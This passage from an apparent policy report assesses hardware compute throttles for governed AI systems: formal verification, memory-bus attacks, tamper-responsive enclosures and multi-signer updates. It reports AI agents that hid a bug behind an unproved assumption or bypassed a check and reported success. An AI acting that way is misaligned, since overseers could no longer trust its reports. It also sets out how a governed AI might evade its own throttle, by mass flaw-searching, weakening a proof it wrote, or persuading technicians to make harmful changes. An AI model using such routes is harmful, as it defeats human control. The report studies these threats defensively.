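AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode and, on some machines, new SEV firmware. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, this flaw and a related one together affect five generations of AMD processors, and the complete fix for both requires a BIOS upgrade (new start-up firmware) from each machine's maker. A virtual machine can confirm through attestation that the fix is in place, so a regulator could refuse licences to unpatched machines, but it would still have to trust AMD about what the new microcode does. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* acknowledges that even a large software company has "very limited to no visibility" into such code.

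Careful design reduces these flaws but does not eliminate them. The best-known software with a mathematical proof of correctness is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel that contains only what has to run at the highest privilege level). Its July 2026 release notes still listed two critical flaws, both in code that the proofs either assumed to be correct or did not cover (seL4, 2026).

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Privilege needed | Fix |
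|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, in Intel SGX (2018) | Software outside an enclave could not read its secrets | The ability to run code, not necessarily control of the kernel | New microcode, and updates to operating systems and hypervisors |
| AMD microcode check (2025) | The processor would accept only microcode that AMD had signed | Administrator | New microcode, firmware and BIOS |
| seL4 on some 32-bit Arm processors (2026) | The kernel's cache-maintenance operations were safe | Authority to manage memory | New kernel version |
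| seL4 with some virtual machines on Intel-type processors (2026) | Unproved code for entering a virtual machine was correct | Control of both the virtual machine and the program that manages it | New kernel version |

The Arm flaw let a program crash the whole system. Such a crash would matter less for a throttle that fails closed, since a crashed monitor can't renew a lease. The other seL4 flaw would be much worse because it let an attacker run code inside the kernel.

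### AI skill at finding and exploiting flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it at first gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, assessing the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of flaws. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos 5 followed in June and was modestly better.

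The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the increase might reflect more searching rather than a better model. AI was also already good at finding flaws. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier (2026) relayed an account that AISLE, an AI-driven team, found 13 of the 14 flaws in the OpenSSL encryption library that were given 2025 identifiers. Three of the flaws in its latest batch dated from 1998 to 2000.

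curl, a data-transfer library that people and AI tools had already examined closely, is the main counterexample. Mythos found only one vulnerability there, as daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports. Epoch AI adds that it was a minor one and came with four false alarms. Perhaps few flaws remained, or perhaps, as curl's maintainer suspects, Mythos is no better at finding them than earlier tools.

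Other results are more relevant to a throttle. VentureBeat reports that Mythos found a flaw in a production hypervisor that let a guest corrupt the host's memory, which a hypervisor is meant to prevent. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Two companies told Anthropic's programme that Mythos could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. An attacker might therefore use one flaw to gain the privileges that another requires, so the privileges in the table above are less of a barrier than they look.

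Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can also develop exploits for closed-source software, and can turn known flaws into exploits before most users have installed the patch. Keeping a monitor's code secret is therefore a weak defence, and slow updates leave the monitor exposed.

### When attackers are neither few nor slow

Threat assessments for AI hardware usually measure an attacker's capability by the number of human specialists it has. Petrie and Aarne, for instance, imagine a state assigning hundreds or thousands of specialists to defeat a treaty. Skilled people are scarce and take months to study an unfamiliar device. An AI system with the same skill can run as many copies as its compute allows, all working on the same firmware.

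A compute limit does little to prevent this. Epoch AI's index uses UK AISI simulations in which each run could use 100 million tokens. Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token and performs two operations per parameter. One such run takes

10⁸ × 10¹² × 2 = 2 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is two millionths of a 10²⁶ limit. Ten thousand runs would use 2% of it. A throttle on total compute would therefore leave a governed system with plenty of capacity to look for flaws in the throttle, unless other rules kept it from doing so.

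Defenders can run the same searches, but they also have to fix what they find. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures up to 22 May for 281 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Maintainers had completed fixes for 97 of the 1,596 reports they had received, about 6%. If the same share of the unreviewed candidates were real, there would be about 19,000 more vulnerabilities, though the firms may have reviewed the most convincing candidates first. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings.

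### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification is meant to show that code has no bugs of a defined class, which searching for bugs can't do. Developers write a specification, which states precisely what the code should do, and then a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A fairly small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

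Suppose a monitor's specification requires its stored total T to equal the number of operations a chip has performed. A programmer stores T as an ordinary 64-bit number, which can't exceed about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and returns to zero when it gets too big. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a chip would reach that point after about two and a half hours. An hour-long test would pass, yet the monitor could never enforce a limit of 10²⁶. A proof would fail at the addition. If a step uses c operations, the computer calculates

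T′ = (T + c) mod 2⁶⁴,

and this equals T + c only while T + c is below 2⁶⁴. The programmer would have to use a larger number format before the checker accepted the proof.

seL4 showed that people could do this for a whole kernel. Klein (2009) described a proof of functional correctness, meaning that the implementation always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, the low-level instructions that programmers write for a particular processor. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, put the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, attributes 11 person-years to the initial correctness proof, which took 200,000 lines to cover about 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

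Later proofs showed that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an automated tool confirms that the compiled program matches the C code. The proofs rule out many common attacks, including those that make a program's instructions run in the wrong order. Heiser notes that the effort of proof grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, which is a further reason for Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small.

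seL4 can also limit a program to, say, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10, which would stop a busy workload from crowding out a monitor on the same processor. In July 2026 the seL4 project announced a correctness proof for the version of the kernel that has this feature, on 64-bit RISC-V processors. The proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress.

CertiKOS is a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, a case the seL4 proofs do not yet cover. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) explains that the CertiKOS proof guarantees that any program behaves the same on the real kernel as on the abstract specification. Komodo is a small monitor that creates enclaves in software on Arm processors. Its developers proved, at the level of assembly code, that it works correctly and that a hostile operating system can't read or alter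 an enclave's contents, apart from leaks outside their model.

Arm's confidential computing relies on firmware called the Realm Management Monitor to keep protected virtual machines separate from the hypervisor. Researchers had already applied formal methods to its specification and a prototype, but Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) warned that relying on a single verification tool could miss bugs. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, they checked the firmware with another tool and found places where the code did not meet its specification.

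### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for almost everyone. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write them, and argued that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proofs. He predicted that AI would change this.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich provide the strongest evidence so far that AI has made formal proof more practical. They directed AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. That figure excludes the rental of several cloud machines and the time of two leading experts, who typed 6,058 prompts and designed many of the key abstractions themselves.

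One part of the proof, which covers any program running at the lowest privilege level, is close to what a throttle needs. The agents proved that every instruction such a program might execute either keeps the machine within a defined set of safe states or passes control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. By induction, no sequence of instructions can corrupt the kernel. The proof also revealed an instruction that lets an ordinary program put the processor to sleep, which is harmless because the timer still wakes the kernel.

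The project found 13 bugs, 10 of them in the kernel. In one, the processor could execute leftover instructions from an earlier program after the kernel had loaded a new one. Ordinary attestation could miss a fault like this, because a hash of the program in memory would still be correct.

Changing verified code also no longer means redoing years of work. The researchers updated the proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time, and the longest took about 12 hours. A throttle's developers could therefore patch a verified monitor and keep it verified.

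Other cost estimates are higher. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated that seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on another AI prover's average of $12.60 per benchmark problem. Flat-rate subscriptions probably understate the cost of the computing behind xv6, and the two projects used different methods. Even $1.8 million is far less than the $10 million to $100 million that Petrie and Aarne suggest for building an interlock into a network card.

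AI systems still have weaknesses in writing proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found high success rates on proofs for systems code but difficulty with abstraction in large systems, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran into the same problem. When one of their agents couldn't prove a function correct, it changed the kernel and added an unproved assumption, which hid a real bug it had not noticed. Another theorem, about crash recovery, was vacuous because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

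The governed system, or a copy of it, might write the proof for a throttle. The checker would reject a false step whoever wrote it, but people would still have to read the assumptions and the final theorem, where a dishonest author could hide a weakness. For xv6, the theorem about what appears on the user's screen depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of the processor model. That is far less than the 1.6 million lines of proof, but still a lot to check for a deliberate trick.

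### What the proofs leave out

A proof can be valid while its specification is wrong. The AI agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) wrote security software and discharged 49,280 proof obligations, the individual facts a prover must establish. Some defects survived, including transposed values in a key-derivation routine that passed every obligation. One agent also bypassed a weak check and reported success. A throttle's developers could similarly prove that a monitor adds up its meter readings correctly, even if the readings themselves are wrong.

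Proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists this assumption along with others about hand-written assembly, start-up code, and devices that access memory directly. The proofs hold only if such devices are absent or well behaved. AI chips and network cards both access memory directly, so a throttle's designers would need verified drivers or hardware that restricts this access. No proof about a kernel would have prevented the AMD flaw, because that flaw was in the processor.

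Researchers have begun to narrow this gap. The xv6 proof covers start-up code, assembly and devices that access memory, and it uses an official model of RISC-V processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with an emulator and two other RISC-V implementations, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but one showed that the disk could carry out requests in a different order from the model, so the proof had to change. The proof also uncovered a bug in the official processor model.

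*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) extended formal proof from software to processor design. In five weeks, one researcher directed AI agents to produce verified software, a compiler and the design of a RISC-V processor, which was then sent for manufacture. A simple processor of this kind might suit a monitor, but manufacturing could still introduce errors, and a modern AI chip is far more complicated.

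The original seL4 confidentiality proof also omits timing. It covers information that passes through the kernel's memory, but not what a program can learn by measuring how long operations take, as attacks such as Spectre do. The xv6 proof does not cover leaks between programs at all. Even a proved kernel might therefore leak the monitor's secrets to the governed system.

The seL4 researchers address this with time protection, which *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes. The operating system gives each program its own part of the large caches. It can't divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a core, so it clears them whenever it switches programs. The length of the switch could also reveal information, because clearing takes longer when there is more to clear. If a switch takes between 40 and 60 microseconds, for example, the system always waits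 the full 60 before starting the next program.

Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no way to clear much of this state, so software couldn't close some of the leaks. A RISC-V prototype developed with ETH Zurich has the missing features, and proofs that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware are under way. A monitor with its own processor avoids much of the problem, although its response times could still leak information.

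Sison also points out that the existing proofs don't quite establish what programmers would expect from the seL4 manual. Calls in which one program waits for another are especially difficult, and a monitor would make such a call to wait for a meter reading.

### Whether proof or attack gains more

Attackers currently have the advantage against throttles built from existing equipment, because flaws are easy to find. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser estimates that such systems contain thousands of faults. An attacker may need only a few of them. The figures for open-source projects show that defenders can't fix flaws as quickly as AI finds them. None of the proofs described here covers an AI chip's firmware or drivers, which a throttle on today's hardware would have to trust.

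The balance probably favors defenders for a new monitor on its own simple processor. Its designers can decide how much code it contains, and the xv6 project shows that AI can help experts verify several thousand lines in a few months. More searching finds more bugs in unproved code, but it can't find a violation of a proved property unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. Defenders could then use their own AI searches to look for flaws in the assumptions, which is where the July 2026 seL4 flaws were. The xv6 proofs don't establish that the system always keeps running, but the monitor's proofs wouldn't have to either, because a lease would stop the chip if the monitor stopped.

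Formal proof helps much less when a monitor uses a language model to judge behaviour. Developers could prove that the surrounding code follows the model's judgements, but they have no comparable specification of a correct judgement.

Regulators may soon have a precedent for asking for such proofs. A draft European security standard for operating systems now includes formal verification among its accepted measures, according to conference abstracts published by seL4 (2026). In the same collection, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argues that security is an economic matter, and that the aim is to make an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere. That reasoning is harder to apply to a governed system, because attacking another system's throttle would not free it from its own.

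## Physical tampering and protective enclosures

Anyone who can open a server can tamper with the hardware that a proof about its monitor relies on. A governed AI system would need a person to do this for it. The most likely person is the chip's owner, who may want to remove the limit for commercial or military reasons and wouldn't need encouragement from the system.

Staff might also unknowingly help a governed system tamper with its throttle. Technicians open servers to replace parts and move cables, usually on a work order. If the system can send them messages, it might pass off a harmful change as a routine repair, or persuade someone to make the change knowingly. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance among the protections at Google's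 data centres. These keep strangers out, but a technician with a work order is allowed in, and the guards may not stop tampering that the owner wants, since they work for the owner.

### Three cheap attacks on server memory

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, which it reaches over a set of wires called the memory bus. Secure enclaves and confidential virtual machines encrypt the data on this bus. In September and October 2025, researchers announced three attacks that defeat this protection with a device placed between the processor and the memory.

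| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham and Durham University | Less than €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Less than $1,000 | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik | Less than $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

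*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, notes that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The Battering RAM team had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, which SecurityWeek says used $10 equipment. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM gets past them. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace, and suggests maintenance staff as one way an attacker might get access.

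SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that WireTap extracted the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. An attacker with this key can forge attestations. TEE.fail extracted the same kind of key from newer machines, including ones that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date, so installing every patch would not have helped.

The attack also undermined attestation for AI chips. Chuang and colleagues ran unprotected work and still passed Nvidia's confidential computing check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, this worked because Nvidia's check depends on the confidential virtual machine beside the AI chip.

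*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report saying that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. The Ritual engineer says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and WireTap less than 45. A machine's owner has physical access, control of the kernel and plenty of time.

The attacks worked partly because the chip companies had weakened their memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers, compared with 512 megabytes in the earlier version for personal computers, so it dropped the checks that detect altered or outdated data. The server version also encrypts the same data at the same address identically every time, which leaks information to anyone monitoring the memory bus. The companies relied on data centres to keep attackers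 away from the bus.

Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale, because even a state would find it uneconomic to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. This is true of attacks that remove the limit from a single chip, but a thief who steals an attestation key from one server can copy it and might use it to fake attestations for many others. A regulator could reduce this risk by tying each licence to one registered device and investigating any device that appears to do more work than its hardware allows.

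### The chip companies' reply, and what has changed

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the threats SEV-SNP addresses. Intel (2025) took the same position on Battering RAM and WireTap, and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the newer attack had not changed the company's position.

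Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. But confidential computing is usually sold on the promise that customers needn't trust the server's operator, and the operator can open the server. The companies' position excludes the most likely physical attacker of a throttle, the owner.

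Some of Intel's recent server processors have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory. It probably does much less against WireTap and TEE.fail, which only read what passes along the bus. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption in existing processors with a microcode update, so those machines will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

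Most of the other changes are ways to check who controls a machine. Every Intel processor that supports this kind of attestation has an identifier that appears in the evidence. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, Google now has a public registry where anyone can check whether an identifier belongs to one of its machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how customers can use it. The registry is recent, since the Ritual engineer's review, apparently from the first half of 2026, found that Google offered no such proof for these machines.

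Intel has specified a more general method that would let any hosting company sign for the processors it controls, but the review found that Intel had not yet released the tools. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes another way to prove that a virtual machine is running in a particular data centre and includes a working version on Google's cloud. Several blockchain networks whose security depended on enclaves have restricted who can join.

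Ansari describes a way to check a chip's location without trusting the host. Trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the method locates whatever holds the chip's key, so it fails if somebody has stolen the key. It also doesn't show who has opened the rack.

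Checking who runs a machine helps a regulator when the developer rents chips from a cloud company that has no interest in helping it cheat. If the operator itself wants the limit removed, which is more likely when an AI company or a government runs its own data centre, the check doesn't help and the hardware needs physical protection.

### How an enclosure detects and responds to tampering

In a common design for tamper-responsive enclosures, a fine electrical conductor runs back and forth through the walls. A circuit inside the enclosure constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage). Drilling or cutting through a wall disturbs the conductor, which changes the reading and triggers a response.

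Petrie and Aarne describe several additions. Radio signals inside the enclosure can reveal an inserted probe, although the prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps them all working if somebody cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne also suggest letting sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the whole system by disabling one part.

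An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery. Manufacturing introduces tiny variations that make each mesh unique, and a device can measure these to produce a secret key whenever it needs it. A mesh used this way is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. If somebody damages the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key, so it can't decrypt its data or sign attestations. If the device also needed the key to request its next lease, it couldn't get permission to keep running.

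PUFs have weaknesses too. Producing the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. When the device uses the key, it passes through ordinary circuits, where an attacker who got inside without damaging the mesh might read it. Losing the key stops an AI chip only if the chip needs something the key protects, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy of that firmware, which would work on every chip.

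How an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what it protects. Erasing the keys is enough to keep an encrypted model secret, but it may not be enough to protect a throttle, since an attacker who wants unlimited computation may not care about the old data. If the chip can run without the keys, erasing them leaves the attacker with a working chip and no limit, so the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently.

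Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts, which might suit existing chips because it requires no change to them. Manufacturers could instead build thousands or millions of one-time switches into new chips that make the chip unusable when triggered. A more experimental option is to put a small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface to destroy it with heat.

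### FIPS 140 and IBM's coprocessors

Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, which are devices that store keys and do calculations with them. The US government certifies these devices under a standard called FIPS 140, which has four levels. Their main physical requirements are:

1. Production-quality parts, with no special physical protection.
2. Coatings or seals that show signs of tampering, or locks that resist picking.
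3. A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if somebody opens a cover or door.
4. A complete protective envelope that detects attempts to get in from any direction and immediately erases the keys, along with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

Even level 4 only requires a device to erase its secrets, not to destroy its processor. A throttle that must disable an AI chip would therefore have to go beyond the standard.

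In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with level 4 certificates, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them. This is only modest evidence of their strength, since both companies reveal little about their defences and a government that had broken one would probably keep it secret.

Petrie and Aarne also mention an older IBM coprocessor that researchers did break, the 4758. It too had a level 4 certificate, but in 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted its keys through a flaw in the banking software it ran, without breaching the enclosure. They needed an insider's permissions, about 20 minutes with the device and a $995 circuit board. IBM later corrected the software. A guarantee processor could fail in the same way, because the governed system constantly sends it data and could exploit a bug without breaking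 the enclosure.

### Heat and repairs

AI chips are much harder to enclose than coprocessors because they produce so much heat. A coprocessor card typically uses a few tens of watts, whereas one of Nvidia's B200 chips can give off 1,200. At that rate, the 72 AI chips in a rack would produce about 86 kilowatts, all of which would have to pass through the protective enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne consider two positions for the enclosure's wall. It could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Or it could surround both, but then air or liquid would have to carry the heat out. Air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, and radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no coolant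 crosses the wall.

The sensors also have to tolerate the ordinary behaviour of an AI chip, whose temperature can change quickly when a job starts or stops. Making them less sensitive avoids false alarms but lets an attacker do more without triggering them.

Repairs are the other difficulty, because ideally nobody would open a sealed enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, which means at most about 363 hardware faults, or one for every 2,400 days that a single chip runs. At that rate, an enclosure around one chip would have a fault about every six and a half years, compared with about every 33 days for an enclosure around a 72-chip rack.

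Restarting a machine often fixes these faults, so many of them wouldn't require anyone to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside to replace those that fail. If one fault in ten permanently disables a chip, a rack would lose five or six of its 72 chips in five years, so it would need nearly 8% more chips to finish with a full set. That exceeds the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept to satisfy a regulation. Spares are also harder to use in Google's clusters, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

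Smaller enclosures reduce the repair problem but have to fit closely around each type of chip, so they take longer to design. Larger ones can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and are probably quicker to deploy, but an attacker who gets into one reaches many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two, since an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring in the specialised tools needed to alter a chip.

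Another approach is to spread the limit throughout the chip, as in Petrie's off-switch, so that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of small security blocks. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors. But Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against attackers who disturb a chip's voltage or analyse its power use. A single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect well, but it is a single point of failure.

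### Inspectors or self-destruction

Given these difficulties, Ansari argues that governance hardware should be designed to deter and detect tampering rather than to be tamper-proof. Cheating should cost companies and other non-state groups more than compliance, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has no power to switch off a reactor, but it combines records of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

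Tamper evidence is also quicker to build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. Data centres typically have cameras already, and seals need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. False alarms do less damage too. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, a self-destruct system would destroy about 100 working chips a year, whereas a seal that looked suspicious would only require an inspection.

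Attackers can defeat seals. Petrie and Aarne cite research by Roger Johnston and others, and note that people can apparently defeat seals from the Cold War. They still expect an attacker to struggle to do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an operator tampers with 5,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors examine 100 at random, and a seal reveals tampering only half the time. The chance that the inspectors find at least one altered chip is

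1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

If the operator tampers with only 50 chips, the chance falls to about 2.5%. This may be acceptable for a compute limit, since 50 chips can't do much of a large training run. But it is a serious problem if the operator can use a key stolen from one of them to authenticate the rest. Imperfect seals are therefore better at protecting a meter on every chip than at protecting a few especially valuable keys.

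Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch tampering before it does harm. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 5,000 unrestricted chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, or 13% of a 10²⁶ limit, so monthly inspections would leave time to react. If all 100,000 chips were unrestricted, they would reach the limit in about 12 days, so inspections would have to be more frequent. Either schedule would do little to deter a governed system that could do serious damage within hours.

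The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest here, because a country that diverts nuclear material still has to build a weapon, while someone who removes the throttle from an AI cluster can use it immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure, if it works, responds as soon as the tampering begins. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the two can't estimate the cost per device.

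Remote reporting could reveal tampering sooner without destroying any chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send a message confirming that its enclosure is intact, so that people can investigate as soon as the messages stop. If the device signs the messages with a key that it loses when somebody breaks in, an attacker can't easily forge them. A regulator could also require such a message before renewing a lease, although an attacker already inside the enclosure might be able to disable the part that enforces the lease.

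## Who writes, signs and updates the monitor

Even a perfect enclosure has to let updates through, because researchers will find bugs in the monitor, AI workloads will change and regulators will revise their rules. An update could raise a limit from 10²⁶ operations to 10³⁰ by changing one number. The enclosure's sensors would detect nothing, and attestation would correctly report the new version. If that version was on the approved list, the chip would keep getting leases. Whoever can change the monitor can therefore lift the limit, so everyone who writes, builds or signs its code is part of the trusted computing base.

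### Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia showed this by accident in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming graphics cards, so on 18 February the company announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, a simple throttle on behaviour. A company spokesman said the limit didn't depend only on the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card), because a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware stopped anyone from removing it. The card went on sale a week later.

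In mid-March Nvidia released a test driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. The company told reporters that the driver had accidentally included code meant for internal development and that it had withdrawn the driver.

The driver came from Nvidia, so nobody had to break the handshake. A signature shows who released software, but not whether they meant to release it or understood what it would do. Withdrawing the driver did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. In May, Nvidia began shipping cards with a revised limiter that required a newer driver, but this did not fix the cards it had already sold.

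The power to lift a limit also attracts criminals. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the mining limit from its cards. The group also leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them.

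### How flexHEG would accept an update

Nvidia's limit depended on a single company. Petrie and Aarne propose that a flexHEG device accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. These parties might include the manufacturer, a regulator and several governments. The guarantee processor computes the update's hash, checks each signature against a stored list of public keys, ignores duplicates, and installs the update once it has counted k valid signers.

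A higher k makes a false update harder to install but a genuine repair easier to block. If n parties can sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block an update by refusing. With seven parties, the choices look like this:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief would need to install a false update | Parties needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |

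These numbers assume that each key is hard to steal, even for someone who has already stolen others. If all seven parties keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw in that model might expose every key. Petrie and Aarne also want signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge, since the chips may stay in use for years.

Different changes could require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. The device can easily check that a new compute limit is between, say, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but it can't generally work out whether new code is stricter or laxer than the old code. Guillotine's rule that tightening control takes fewer administrators than loosening it would therefore work for settings but not for code.

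An update can also change who may approve later updates. This is useful if a signer goes out of business or loses a key, but a group with enough signatures could also remove the other parties from the list of approved signers and keep control permanently. Changes to this list probably need more signatures than any other update.

After an incident, people may also want to know who signed what. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but it is much harder to prove that a party did not approve one. Petrie and Aarne think this would require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the party's private key.

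### Making operators install the update

If a flexHEG device only provides evidence about past work, updates can be voluntary, because its certificate states which set of rules it applied. Voluntary updates don't work for enforcing new rules, because an operator who dislikes the rules can decline to install them. Petrie and Aarne propose that each lease state a minimum version of the monitor. The guarantee processor stops the chip if its lease has expired or if its own version is below that minimum.

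Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 7 on 1 March, and the signers approve version 8 the same day. New leases then require version 8. A chip that has just received a three-month lease could keep running version 7 until June, but one with a one-day lease would have to update by 2 March. An attacker can compare the two versions to find the flaw, then exploit it on chips still running version 7.

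But a rule that forces everyone to update quickly can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad monitor update could stop every chip in a cluster, so a regulator would want to test each update on a small group of chips before raising the minimum version for the rest.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest delivering leases through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. An operator could then receive frequent leases without giving the regulator or anyone else a channel for taking data out. The regulator would still need another way to receive evidence of compliance, because the monitor couldn't send it back through the diode.

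### A baseline that nobody can take away

Owners may worry that the signers will later impose much harsher rules. To reassure them, Petrie and Aarne suggest building in a minimal version of the monitor that slows the chip but nobody can revoke. Owners could always fall back on this version, whatever the signers did.

The baseline's speed is hard to choose. Suppose it lets chips run at a tenth of the normal 10¹⁵ operations a second. That may be too slow for an owner who serves paying customers. Yet 100,000 chips at that speed would together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days. If the baseline itself limited total operations, it would prevent this but no longer guarantee that the owner could keep working.

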